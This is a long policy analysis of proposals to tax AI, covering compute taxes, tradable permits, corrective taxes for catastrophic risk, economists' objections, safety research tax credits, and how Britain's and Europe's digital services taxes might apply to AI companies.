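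The slowdown essay proposes taxing all the compute a company uses for research and development, because the final training run accounts for only about a tenth of it. Much of the rest goes to experiments that make later models more efficient. The tax would start above a threshold, to spare small companies, and rise progressively up to a hard cap on research and development compute. A second cap would limit individual training runs. Companies with an approved plan for managing the risks could get a higher research allowance.

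A tax on GPUs, as Jones suggested, would be simpler but much less precise, because the same chips also run finished models. The essay *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* uses the economists Korinek and Lockwood's distinction between taxing the stock of chips and data centres and taxing the flow of compute that companies use. A tax on the stock is a tax on capital, and a company owes it even on idle machines.

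A GPU tax at a constant rate would delay scaling but not slow it for long. If labs kept their chip budgets the same, a 100% tax would halve the number of chips they could buy. Gan's model assumes that compute doubles every six months, so the tax would set labs back about six months, after which compute would grow as fast as before. To reduce growth from fourfold a year to twofold, the tax rate would have to be 100% in the first year, 300% in the second and 700% in the third, making chips two, four and then eight times their untaxed price. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* presents a model in which higher chip prices also increase safety if the cost of making an AI system safe rises quickly with its capability.

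### Tradable permits

A government could limit frontier training with tradable permits instead of a compute tax. It would issue permits for the total amount of training it wanted to allow, and companies would trade them at a market price. A tax would set the price but let companies train as much as they were willing to pay for.

A tax and a permit system have different effects when demand changes. Suppose labs would use 100 units of compute a year without any charge, and 2 units fewer for every $1 million charged per unit. A tax of $20 million per unit would reduce use to 60 units. Issuing 60 permits would do the same, and each would sell for $20 million. If AI then became more profitable and the labs wanted 40 more units at every price, they would use 100 units under the tax, as many as before it was introduced. Under the permit system they would still use 60, and the price of a permit would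 rise to $40 million.

A tax works well if harm rises gradually with compute, because some extra compute does limited damage and a tax avoids the risk of setting too tight a limit on the industry. Controlling the quantity of compute matters more if harm jumps at some level. The slowdown essay therefore favours caps for loss of control and catastrophic misuse, and taxes for harms such as unemployment. This is a problem for supporters of a tax to slow AI development, because catastrophe is the harm they most want to prevent.

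In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) proposes permits based on risk as well as compute. A regulator would cap the total compute for high-stakes training runs, and independent evaluators would assign each developer a risk multiplier. For example, a developer with strong safeguards might need 5 permits for a run that uses 10 units of compute, while one with weak safeguards might need 20. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system. Christoph acknowledges that developers might split their work to stay below the thresholds and that governments might misuse the monitoring to watch private companies.

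Without such multipliers, trading could increase risk. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, but the slowdown essay points out that compute is more dangerous in frontier research than at an ordinary start-up. The leading lab would probably bid the most for permits, so trading could concentrate the allowed compute in the riskiest run. Multipliers could correct this only if evaluators could estimate relative risk reasonably well.

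Some cap-and-trade plans for AI would not slow scaling. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a plan to reduce emissions and help smaller companies. It would limit the power used for inference but not for training. To discourage companies from moving abroad, it would give them free allowances in proportion to their computation multiplied by an efficiency benchmark. A company that did more computation would receive more allowances, so the formula would reward efficiency without firmly limiting the total.

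### How high a corrective tax would be

A corrective tax on a training run would equal the probability of catastrophe that the run adds, multiplied by the value of what the catastrophe would destroy. Using the earlier figure of $3.4 quadrillion for all American lives, at $10 million each, the tax on a run that adds 0.01 percentage points of risk would be $340 billion. That is almost four times the $91 billion that Anthropic and OpenAI together take in each year, by the earlier estimate. No lab could pay it, so the tax would effectively ban such a run.

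| Added chance that everyone dies | Corrective tax on the run |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $340 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $34 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $3.4 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | $34 million |

If two experts' estimates of the probability differ a hundredfold, so do the taxes they would set. An expert who puts the added risk at one in a million would charge $3.4 billion, slightly more than Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX for a month of compute at full capacity. A large lab might well pay that and carry on. An expert who puts the risk a hundred times higher would set a tax that amounts to a ban, and nobody has data that could settle which estimate is right.

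Averaging the two estimates still gives a prohibitive tax, about $172 billion, because the higher estimate dominates. The middle of the three rows, which is a factor of ten from each expert's estimate, gives $34 billion, but there is no strong reason to prefer that method. Extending the calculation to the world's roughly 8 billion people, at the same value per life, would multiply every figure by more than 20. Subtracting the benefits that a model brings to people other than its developer would lower the figures.

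It is also unclear how much risk any one run adds. If a rival would train a similar model three months later, cancelling the first run mainly delays the danger. Each lab could then argue that its own contribution is close to zero, even though the labs together create a large risk. A government would have to assess the risk from all the labs together and divide the tax among them, and the formula provides no obvious way to do that.

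A more practical approach is to use the tax much like a cap. The government would choose a target, such as halving the growth of the largest training runs, and adjust the rate until companies met it. It would still need a view on how dangerous scaling is, but it would no longer have to turn that view into a precise price.

Governments could also change the rate as they learn. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, find that any fixed AI tax does badly if policymakers are wrong about whether AI replaces workers or makes them more productive. They propose taxing automation when real wages fall and subsidising it when real wages rise. Catastrophic risk has no equivalent of wage figures, so governments would need other signals, such as safety tests and near misses, because they can't wait to observe the main harm before raising the rate. Gan (2026), in *Safety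 Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, also cites a finding by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles that taxes fall short when developers hold different beliefs about the risk.

### Whether a rough tax is better than none

Supporters reply that today's price for catastrophic risk is zero, which is too low if there is any real risk. Even a tax set below the true harm brings the price closer to the right level. Suppose a training run does $340 billion of expected harm and the tax is $3.4 billion. The developer cancels the run if it expects to gain less than $3.4 billion from it, and society is better off unless other people would have benefited enormously. A tax this low is unlikely to stop a run that should go ahead, although it also fails to stop many harmful ones.

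Christoph makes a similar argument from the European carbon market. Regulators first issued too many permits, and the price crashed. They later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47%. But carbon regulators had years to correct their mistake, and regulators of frontier AI may not have that long if one badly judged training run can cause the catastrophe.

A low tax may also stop the wrong training runs. It deters the runs that companies value least, which is normally an advantage because society gives up little, but in AI the runs that companies value most may also be the most dangerous. A $3.4 billion charge could drive a smaller developer out of frontier training without affecting the leader's largest run. The danger that companies will treat the tax as a mere fee is also more serious in AI, as Faivre and Cen note, because no later payment could undo the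 harm. These problems strengthen the case for the slowdown essay's combination of a tax and a hard cap, because the cap would bind even a lab willing to pay the tax.

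## The case against a special tax on AI

Most economists who oppose a special tax on AI object that it would fall on inputs to production. Businesses buy much of the compute and many of the tokens that AI companies sell, and use them to make other goods and services. The standard advice in economics is to tax consumption or pure profit, not what firms buy from each other. Most of these economists accept that governments need revenue, and some want the owners of AI companies to pay more of it.

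### Why economists dislike taxing what firms use

Suppose AI can process an insurance claim for $6 and staff can process it for $7. A $2 tax on the AI makes it more expensive than the staff, so the insurance office switches to staff. Its customers pay $1 more per claim, and the government collects nothing because the office no longer buys the AI. If the government had charged customers $1 per claim instead, they would have paid the same amount, but the office would have kept the cheaper method and the government would have collected the dollar. The AI tax wastes $1 of work on every claim, assuming the staff would otherwise do other work worth $7. If they would be unemployed, the waste is smaller.

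Diamond and Mirrlees, in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I*, proved a general version of this in 1971. Production is efficient when the economy can't make more of one thing without making less of another. Diamond and Mirrlees showed that governments should generally keep production efficient even when they have to use taxes that distort people's choices, as real governments do with taxes on goods and wages.

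They start their proof by supposing that the best possible tax system left production inefficient. The economy could then produce more from the same resources, so if the government slightly cut the tax on something that households buy but don't sell, such as electricity, producers could meet the extra demand. Some people would be better off and nobody worse off, so the original system can't have been the best possible. Taxes on intermediate goods, which firms sell to other firms, make production inefficient, so the best system has none.

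The proof assumes that producers don't harm consumers outside the market. A training run that endangers the public breaks this assumption, so a corrective tax on it can make the economy more efficient. Someone who accepts the theorem can therefore still support a tax on dangerous training runs, but would have no reason to tax the insurance office's claims processing. This favours a narrow tax on the largest runs over a general tax on compute.

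Another condition is that competition leaves no pure profit, or that the government taxes it away. Otherwise a tax on a company's inputs can reach profit that other taxes miss. *Production Efficiency and Private Shares* (2010) finds that taxing sales between firms can be worthwhile when there is no profit tax, but that a profit tax would be a perfect substitute. This gives only limited support to an AI tax. Loss-making labs have no untaxed profit for an input tax to reach. The large cloud companies do have lightly taxed profits, according to estimates Ramzanali cites, but under the theory the remedy is a better profit tax.

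Jacquet and Lehmann (2025) argue in *Generalized Production Efficiency* that the crucial condition is that the tax system can compensate the people who lose from a change in production. Suppose AI raises total output but lowers clerks' wages and raises engineers' wages. A government with separate tax schedules for clerks and engineers could offset these wage changes and leave everyone at least as well off. Real income taxes usually apply one schedule to all wages, so they can't do this precisely. A government then has to weigh the gain in output against the effect on inequality, and a tax on AI might be justified. This strengthens the case for taxing AI to protect workers, but not the case for taxing it to improve safety.

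Even where the best rate is zero, a low rate does little damage, because the loss grows with the square of the rate. Take the earlier invented example of $100 billion in AI spending that falls by 2% for each percentage point of tax. The loss is what buyers would have gained, beyond the cost, from the AI use that the tax deters:

| Rate | Revenue | Value lost | Loss per dollar raised |
|---|---|---|---|
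| 0.1% | $99.8 million | $0.1 million | 0.1 cents |
| 5% | $4.5 billion | $250 million | 6 cents |
| 25% | $12.5 billion | $6.25 billion | 50 cents |

The efficiency objection is therefore weak against a 0.1% levy for safety work but much stronger against a tax high enough to slow scaling, which could be worthwhile only if it prevented a large harm. The table also leaves out any benefit that AI brings to people other than the buyer, and counting it would raise the losses.

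### Albrecht's argument and McCluskey's reply

In June 2026, Brian Albrecht, chief economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, applied this reasoning to AI in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*. Drug companies, weather services and banks all use compute, so a tax on it raises the cost of everything they make. Albrecht compares this to tariffs, where a 10% charge on imported car parts can grow into a 30% tax on the finished car. The comparison overstates the problem for most AI taxes, because costs multiply like that when a government taxes the same thing at several stages. If compute makes up a tenth of a drug company's costs, a single 10% tax on compute raises the company's total costs by 1%.

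Albrecht also objects that data centres are capital, and that taxing capital discourages the investment that makes AI cheaper. If investors can easily put their money elsewhere, workers bear the cost through lower wages. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, supports this with a review suggesting that 1% more capital per worker raises wages by about 3%. That looks far too high, because in a standard model where capital earns a third of national income, wages would rise by about 0.3%.

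Perhaps the government should even subsidise compute, because companies that build chips and find new uses for AI teach others how to do it and don't capture all of the benefit. Albrecht doesn't go as far as recommending a subsidy, partly because Nvidia may already capture most of the gain from improving its own chips. Albrecht is also wary of arguments from externalities, since anyone can assert that AI is wonderful or that it will kill everyone. This wariness is reasonable when estimates of the risk differ a hundredfold, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero.

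The practical objections are about definitions and revenue. A law would have to distinguish a chip training a language model from one rendering a video game, and firms would relabel their work or lobby for exemptions. Albrecht also thinks compute is too small a tax base to pay for a basic income without extremely high rates. This is a problem for plans to support displaced workers, but a small base can fund an agency that needs $100 million a year.

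Albrecht agrees that the tax would slow automation, but considers that a drawback. According to ICLE's *Brian Albrecht Cited in The New York Times on AI Tax Proposals*, Albrecht defends the conventional view only as long as AI has not fully displaced human labour.

Peter McCluskey, whose proposal Albrecht criticised, replied on the blog Bayesian Investor. He accepts that a compute tax is inefficient but says Albrecht is answering a different question. He argues that if AI suddenly replaced many workers, tax revenue would fall just as people needed more help, and the government could face a debt crisis. His plan starts with a 30% value-added tax (VAT), a 2% tax on land value and a 35% corporate tax. These would still leave a gap of a trillion dollars, which a temporary compute tax would help fill. McCluskey wants policy to avoid outcomes from which society can't recover, even at some cost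 in wealth.

This is a good reply to the efficiency argument, because Diamond and Mirrlees assume that the government can set consumption taxes freely, whereas McCluskey thinks a VAT above 30% would drive too much trade onto the black market. But the reply is about government debt, and McCluskey calls the slower adoption of robots only a "minor bonus". It therefore supports preparing a compute tax for an emergency more than introducing one now.

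Opponents of an AI tax also disagree about what to tax instead. Albrecht prefers a broad consumption tax, and cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's point that a company with 1,000 workers pays more in total taxes than one that earns the same revenue with 1,000 machines. Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* for taxing income from capital more heavily, whether or not it comes from AI. They worry that a narrow AI tax would create a "fiscal illusion" that the government had dealt with its debt.

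### Korinek and Lockwood's two stages

Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* examines how governments should raise money if AI comes to do almost all valuable work. Rich countries rely heavily on taxing wages, but wages would then be a shrinking share of the economy.

In the first stage of their scenario, people earn less from work but still do most of the consuming, so governments should rely mainly on consumption taxes. Taxes on capital income discourage saving. Suppose savings earn 5% a year, so a dollar grows to $4.32 in 30 years. A 40% tax on the return lowers it to 3%, so the dollar grows to only $2.43. A constant 25% consumption tax takes a fifth of the money's buying power whether its owner spends it now or in 30 years, so it doesn't penalise saving.

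This argument applies only to the normal return, which is the minimum that investors need to put money into something. Any return above that is an economic rent, such as a monopoly profit. Governments can tax rents heavily without discouraging investment, but rents are hard to identify. A lab's huge profit might be a rent, or it might be the reward for an investment that could easily have failed.

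In the second stage, AI systems control most of the capital and use a growing share of output for their own purposes. Consumption taxes don't cover that share, so governments have to tax the capital itself. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate is one minus the weight people give next year's wellbeing relative to this year's. If that weight is 96%, the rate is 4%. Under different assumptions, including rapid growth, the rate rises to about 11%.

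| Tax | While people do most of the consuming | Once AI systems absorb much of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and digital services | On sales to final consumers only | Misses a growing share |
| Compute and robots | A fallback if consumption taxes hit their limits | A main source of revenue |
| Rents | Worth taxing | Worth taxing |

They would therefore accept a token tax today if businesses were exempt. A person who pays for Claude to plan a holiday would pay the tax, but the insurance office would not pay it when using AI to process claims. Albrecht points out that a token tax with this exemption is just a sales tax on consumer AI services.

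Korinek and Lockwood's framework supports applying ordinary sales taxes to AI subscriptions and taxing AI companies' rents. They also favor public funds that own shares in AI companies, because the public's income would then rise if AI became very profitable. But they recommend taxing most goods at the same rate in today's economy, so their framework gives little support to a higher rate on AI alone. They also advise exempting AI development from compute taxes, whereas a tax to slow scaling would target that development.

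However, they consider taxes only as a way to raise revenue. In a footnote, they exclude taxes that correct for harms, including existential risk. Their work is a good reason to doubt a general compute tax as a way to raise money, but it is not evidence against a tax on dangerous training.

Taxing AI companies like everyone else would not be neutral either. Korinek and Lockwood explain that letting companies deduct the cost of equipment immediately can be sensible, because it exempts the normal return on the investment and taxes only the profit above that. But if a company can also deduct the interest on money it borrowed to buy the equipment, its tax rate on the investment can fall below zero, which means the government is subsidising the data centre. Ramzanali argues that preferential tax rules partly fund the AI boom. Removing such a subsidy would address that complaint without a special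 tax on AI, but the revenue would fund AI safety only if the law reserved it for that purpose.

### Would the tax favour foreign models?

In May 2026 the American investor Mark Cuban proposed a federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens on commercial AI providers. He expected it to raise about $10 billion a year at first, and would exempt open-source models and models that people run on their own devices. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, replied that the tax would fall on American companies and make foreign models more attractive, Digital Today reported. David Friedman similarly argued that the tax would work like a subsidy for foreign AI because business customers could send their requests to providers abroad, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026).

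The strength of this objection depends on the rate and on whom the law taxes. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens would add 5% to a price of $10 but double a price of 50 cents, so customers of cheap models would have the most reason to buy from abroad. A government could instead tax the customer's purchase wherever the provider is based, as countries with a VAT generally do with imports. Paid foreign services would then have no tax advantage, though free models still would.

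Few businesses would change supplier to avoid a 0.1% levy, and even 3% may be tolerable. The AI Daily Brief notes that Dario Amodei suggested a 3% levy on revenue from AI models in a 2025 interview and called it reasonable, although it was against his own economic interest.

Luckey also warned that the government would build a system to track all AI use. Providers already count tokens for billing, so they could report totals without revealing who asked for what. Luckey's worry would be more serious if the government tried to tax models that people run on their own computers.

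The competitiveness objection is more serious for a tax meant to slow scaling. American labs could lose ground to foreign rivals that paid no tax. This should also worry people who want slower scaling, since a foreign lab in the lead might take fewer precautions and would be harder for the United States to regulate. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, goes further and argues that a US tax would not slow AI worldwide and would only send investment abroad. That is too strong, because data centres take years to move, as McCluskey points out.

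ITIF also wants AI to raise US productivity growth, which is officially projected to be 1.4% a year until 2035. If growth were 3% instead, as was common in the 1960s, output per hour after ten years would be 17% higher than at the projected rate. ITIF doesn't estimate how much of this gain a compute tax would prevent. Most of the gain would presumably come from ordinary businesses using AI, so a tax on only the largest training runs would put less of it at risk in the short term than a broader one.

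### Paying labs to do safety research

Some people who want more safety work would rather reward it than tax AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. It pressed Republicans to include the credit in the 2025 budget reconciliation package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025).

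The formula is simple:

credit = 25% × qualifying research spending

To qualify, a company must spend more on such research than it did the year before, publish its findings and maintain a public policy on how it will manage the risks of more capable models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* would end the scheme after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* gives the example of a company called Matrix that earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. The formula gives $10 million. A tax credit of that size would normally cut Matrix's tax bill by the full $10 million. But Haykel treats it as income on which Matrix pays no tax, which at the 21% federal rate saves only $2.1 million, or about 5% of the research spending. The law would have to specify which treatment applies.

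Under either version, a company that owes no tax gets nothing at first. A loss-making lab such as OpenAI could at best save the credit for a profitable year, if the law allowed it. Haykel suggests making the credit refundable, so the government pays the company in cash, or transferable, so the company can sell it to one that owes tax. Without one of these changes, the credit would mostly reward companies like Google that already have plenty of profit to pay for research.

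The public may also pay for research that would have happened anyway. If Matrix spends $40 million on research and receives a full 25% credit, the government pays $10 million. That buys $10 million of extra research if Matrix would have spent $30 million without the credit, but only $1 million if it would have spent $39 million. The rule that spending must rise each year does little to prevent this, because a growing lab's spending would probably rise regardless. Paying only for the increase would cost less, but a lab that did more research this year would then have to spend more next year to qualify.

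Deciding which research counts is also hard. The eight qualifying areas include data privacy, robustness and "human-AI collaboration", and a lab that wants to sell a reliable product already works on all of them. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) acknowledges that many safety benchmarks mostly track a model's general capability, but replies that labs already have every incentive to improve capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy. But a lab could divert the subsidy without an elaborate scheme, by describing more of its existing research as safety work and earning 25 cents on each relabelled dollar. Publication would help outsiders notice this, and audits would help more.

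Arbel models the tax credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded research into rare diseases and was followed by hundreds of treatments. Drug companies had money but were spending it elsewhere, as AI labs are now. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a safety team and, by Arbel's account, gave it 1–2%. But regulators can check whether a drug treats a particular rare disease, and they have no comparable test for whether research has made AI safer. The Act also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales, so the tax credit doesn't explain all of its success.

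### Rewards with penalties attached

*Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) proposes combining a research credit with incentives for customers to buy safe products. The government would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that labs invest tens to hundreds of times more in making AI powerful than in making it safe. They aim to make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, so that American labs don't fall behind China.

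Arbel suggests giving customers a 10% credit on tokens from certified models. This would partly answer Luckey's objection, because foreign providers would have to meet the same standard for their American customers to qualify. If the credit applied to half of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annual revenue, estimated earlier at $91 billion, it would cost about $4.5 billion a year, far more than any safety agency needs. It would also make AI cheaper to use, which is the opposite of what supporters of slower scaling want. And nobody can yet reliably test some of the properties Arbel wants to certify, such as resistance to deceptive behaviour. Arbel would start with common-sense requirements and update them every six or twelve months.

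An earlier version of the plan, in *TAX LEVERS FOR A SAFER AI FUTURE* (Arbel 2025), put more weight on penalties and included tax surcharges that rise with the seriousness of the violation. A surcharge on profits would not affect a lab that makes a loss, and a lab that never received a tax benefit would have nothing to give back. The revenue would also be unreliable, as with any deterrent tax. The tax authority would need expert help to decide which developers were unsafe, and the government would have to pay for that help from another source.

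A government could avoid some of these problems by attaching the credit to a levy on revenue. At a 1% rate, Anthropic would owe about $680 million a year. If it could subtract a quarter of its approved safety spending, $400 million of research would cut the bill by $100 million, even in a year when the company lost money. AI companies would pay for the incentive, and the rest of the levy could fund auditors to check that the research was real.

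## What digital services taxes have covered, raised and provoked

A digital services tax (DST) applies to a large digital firm's revenue from local users, regardless of the firm's profit or where it is based. Legislators designed these taxes for search engines, social networks and online marketplaces, but the taxes' record is the best available guide to how a revenue levy on AI companies would work.

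DSTs exist because of a gap in the international rules on taxing profit. The UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025) explains that a country can generally tax a foreign company's profit only to the extent that the company has physical activity there. If a search engine's engineers and servers are outside Britain, Britain may have little profit to tax, even if the company earns a lot from showing adverts to British users.

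In 2018 the European Union considered a common digital tax as a stopgap while governments negotiated new global rules. Ireland has consistently opposed an EU-wide tax, according to Interfax's *Трамп поручил расследовать действия ЕС в отношении технологических компаний США*. Several countries instead introduced their own taxes, which they presented as temporary but kept because the global negotiations stalled.

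### How the British tax works

A corporate group pays Britain's digital services tax only if its search engines, social media platforms and online marketplaces together bring in more than £500 million a year in revenue worldwide and more than £25 million from British users. The tax is 2% of the revenue from British users above the first £25 million, according to HMRC's *Digital Services Tax Manual*, the British tax authority's guide for its own staff.

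Lantern, a hypothetical Californian search engine, earns £2 billion worldwide and £225 million from British users, so it passes both thresholds. After the exemption it has £200 million of taxable revenue and owes £4 million. If it also pays British corporation tax, it can usually deduct the £4 million from its taxable profit, which saves it £1 million at the main rate of 25%.

Companies with low profits can choose a different calculation:

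tax = 0.8 × operating margin × revenue after the exemption

The operating margin is the share of British revenue left after running costs. With a margin of 1%, Lantern would owe 0.8 × 0.01 × £200 million, or £1.6 million. The two methods produce the same bill at a margin of 2.5%. A company that makes a loss on its British business owes nothing, so the British tax isn't purely a tax on revenue.

Lantern also has to work out how much of its revenue is British. Revenue from an advert counts if a British user sees the advert, even if the advertiser is a German car maker. When one campaign reaches people in several countries, Lantern divides the revenue on a "just and reasonable" basis.

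A company locates its users from information it already holds, such as delivery addresses, payment details and IP addresses. It has to establish where a user normally lives, which may not be where they were at the time of the sale. In HMRC's example, a customer with billing and delivery addresses in Runcorn, England, still counts as British when ordering from an IP address in Lesotho. If a company has only an IP address, it can normally use that.

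Marketplaces pay the tax on their fees, not on the value of the goods that other people sell through them. A retailer's sales of its own stock on its own website are exempt. If the buyer or the seller is in another country with a similar tax, the marketplace can claim relief, and Britain then taxes only half of its revenue from that sale.

### What Britain has collected

Britain's digital services tax raised £380 million in 2021-22, almost 40% more than the £275 million the government had forecast. Receipts have risen every year since. They reached £944 million in 2025-26, according to CCIA (2026), a technology industry association that opposes the tax. Britain's official forecaster expects £1.4 billion in 2030-31, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Digital Services Tax Revenue in UK to Hit £1.4 Billion by 2031* (2025).

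Only 32 companies paid the UK's digital services tax in 2025-26, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Share of Non-US Companies Paying UK Digital Services Tax Rises* (2026), so the average bill was about £30 million. HMRC spent £6.3 million setting up the tax, less than 1% of what the tax now raises in a year. HMRC has found no avoidance or fraud, and its disagreements with companies have mostly been about interpreting the law. Companies have promptly paid all the tax that HMRC identified as due.

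This is the government's assessment of its own tax, but it is what one would expect, because a revenue tax gives companies few costs to manipulate and HMRC can deal individually with 32 taxpayers. A levy on frontier developers would have even fewer taxpayers. The low-profit option brings costs back into the calculation, and it would matter much more for AI companies because many of them make losses.

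The DST's £944 million was only about 0.1% of the £966.4 billion HMRC collected in 2025-26 (Beyond the Vote, 2026), but it would cover the AI Security Institute's allocation for that year 14 times over. Britain spends the money on public services in general.

The UK's 2% tax has not visibly discouraged people from using the services it covers. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of British internet users on social media rose from 88% to 96%, and the share using online marketplaces rose from 81% to 90%. The UK government accepts that this is not conclusive, since both shares might have grown faster without the tax. The figures mildly support the case for a small levy, but they don't help predict the effect of a tax high enough to slow AI development. The review also found that some companies had raised prices to recover part of the tax.

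### The other European taxes

France introduced its tax in 2019. Italy and Austria followed in 2020, as did Britain, and Spain in 2021. They began on these terms:

| Country | Rate | Worldwide threshold | Local threshold | What the tax covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2% | £500 million of covered revenue | £25 million | Search engines, social media, online marketplaces |
| France | 3% | €750 million of covered revenue | €25 million | Targeted advertising, platforms that connect users, sales of user data |
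| Italy | 3% | €750 million of any revenue | €5.5 million | Advertising, platforms that connect users, sales of user data |
| Spain | 3% | €750 million of any revenue | €3 million | Advertising, platforms that connect users, sales of user data |
| Austria | 5% | €750 million of any revenue | €25 million | Online advertising |

Italy removed its local threshold starting in 2025, which brought in large companies with only small digital sales in the country. In October 2025, French legislators proposed raising their country's rate to 15%, then scaled this back to 6%, along with a higher worldwide threshold of €2 billion, according to Mondaq's *If Countries Dish Out More DSTs, Section 899 Could Be Back*. France was still only considering an expansion in September 2026. Britain's rate remains 2%, and Travers Smith's *Budget 2026* (2026) lists no change to the DST among the main business tax measures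 in the October Budget.

The British tax appears to raise the most of any DST. CCIA puts French DST revenue for 2024 at $866 million and says the British figure is nearly 10% higher, but it is comparing pounds with dollars. Britain's £944 million is about $1.3 billion, roughly 50% more than the French figure.

The worldwide thresholds look similar but would affect AI companies differently. Anthropic easily passes the Italian, Spanish and Austrian thresholds, which count revenue of any kind. The British and French thresholds count only revenue from the covered services, so an AI company could earn tens of billions and remain below them if most of its revenue came from other services.

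### Whether the taxes reach AI

None of the five taxes covers the most valuable AI business, selling access to models. When the insurance office's software sends a claim to Claude, Anthropic is not showing an advert, running a marketplace or selling data about users. The British tax also does not cover cloud computing, as the research group TaxWatch notes. Amazon therefore pays DST on the commission it charges other sellers in its British marketplace, but not on what it earns from renting computers to AI developers.

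Chatbots are harder to classify. In Britain, the main question is whether a chatbot is an internet search engine, which the law doesn't define. HMRC uses the term's ordinary meaning. Its manual page, *DST16200*, broadly describes a search engine as an online service whose core purpose is to let users search for webpages or information across the internet. The results are usually a list of links "or other information" ordered by relevance.

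A service that answers every question by searching the web and citing what it finds would probably meet that description. A general chatbot probably wouldn't, because people also use it to write code, draft letters and summarise documents they already have. But if most of its users came to use it instead of Google, HMRC could reasonably argue that searching had become its core purpose. The company could argue that the chatbot's other uses show otherwise, and a tribunal might have to decide.

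A good deal of money depends on whether HMRC classifies chatbots as search engines, because the British digital services tax covers a search engine's subscriptions as well as its adverts. HMRC's *DST26000*, which explains how to attribute revenue to British users, includes subscription fees and payments for premium services. A chatbot company would therefore owe tax on its British subscribers' monthly fees if HMRC classified the chatbot as a search engine, and otherwise would owe nothing on those fees or on adverts inside the chatbot.

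Google's search engine remains a search engine when it puts an AI-written summary above the links, so adverts on that page should be taxable as before. But HMRC tests each online service in a group separately. If users moved from the search page to a separate Google chatbot app, Google could still earn some of the same advertising revenue but no longer owe the tax on it. This would be leakage even if Google had no tax motive for the change.

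Some chatbots look things up with another company's search engine. When a website shows results from another company's search technology, HMRC normally treats that company as the provider of the search engine. The search company might then owe tax on the fees it received for British users' searches, while the chatbot company paid nothing on its subscriptions.

Continental taxes are more likely to cover adverts inside chatbots. Austria taxes online advertising itself, so it doesn't need to decide whether a chatbot is a search engine. The French, Italian and Spanish taxes also cover advertising directly, though France's applies only to targeted adverts, which would probably include one that a chatbot chose based on a user's earlier questions. These four taxes generally don't cover a chatbot's subscription fees, so a company that moved from adverts to subscriptions would owe less tax.

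### Extending a DST to AI

In September 2026 more than 20 British campaign groups asked the government to extend the digital services tax to AI companies. Their letter, Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax say civil society* (2026), argues that this would give the British public a share of what foreign AI companies earn in Britain. The groups suggest spending the tax revenue on cheaper bus fares, electricity bills or local communities, and don't mention AI safety. They also report that Italy and Malaysia have widened or raised their taxes and that Poland is considering a similar step.

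Pasquale Tridico, an Italian member of the European Parliament, said in 2024 that AI should be taxed across Europe but admitted he was unsure how, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). A DST is one way, since a legislature could add model access and chatbot subscriptions to the services it covers. Ramzanali, however, lists DSTs and taxes on AI revenue as separate options.

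Britain might raise roughly £69 million a year from a 2% tax on Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue from British users. The two companies have a combined annual revenue of about $91 billion, by the earlier estimate, or £70 billion at $1.30 to the pound. If 5% of that comes from British users, which is a guess, the tax would apply to £3.5 billion, less the two companies' exemptions. The £69 million would be slightly more than the AI Security Institute's budget for 2025/26 and about 7% of what the DST raises now.

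The low-profit option could reduce the £69 million to nothing. Anthropic's operating margin in the third quarter of 2026 was about minus 3%. If its British business had the same margin for the whole year, it would choose that option and owe no tax. A slightly profitable lab could argue that more of the cost of training its models belonged to its British sales. To get a dependable income from AI companies, Parliament would have to deny them the option or set a minimum payment.

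An extension that also covered cloud computing could tax the same activity several times. Suppose the insurance office pays £100 for its software, the software company pays Anthropic £60 of that, and Anthropic spends £40 of the £60 on rented compute. If all three suppliers were large enough to pay a 2% tax, they would owe £2, £1.20 and £0.80, a total of £4, which is twice what a single company would owe if it did everything itself. The government's review acknowledges the same problem in the existing DST, which gives no relief when it applies at several points in a supply chain.

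Locating the user would be harder too. Lantern knows roughly where people see its adverts, but Anthropic may know only that an American software company is buying tokens. The software company would have to tell Anthropic how much of its use came from Britain. A tax limited to chatbot subscriptions would avoid this problem, because the provider has the customer's payment details, but it would miss much of Anthropic's revenue.

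### American retaliation

The United States has opposed DSTs from the beginning, because most of the companies that pay them are American. Its main means of retaliating is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets it put tariffs on a country whose practices it finds both harmful to American commerce and either unreasonable or discriminatory. The law doesn't limit the size of the tariffs or how long they last, although the government must review them after four years, according to Mondaq's *Trade Policy Plan B* (2026).

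The United States first investigated France's digital services tax, in 2019. It opened investigations into other countries' taxes in 2020, and in January 2021 it also found against Britain's. In June 2021 the Biden administration announced 25% tariffs on about $2 billion of goods from Britain, Italy, Spain, Austria, India and Turkey, but immediately suspended them to allow time for talks. It cancelled them that November, after the countries agreed to withdraw their taxes once new global rules took effect. Both the Biden and Trump administrations have therefore objected to these taxes, though Trump has pressed the objection much harder.

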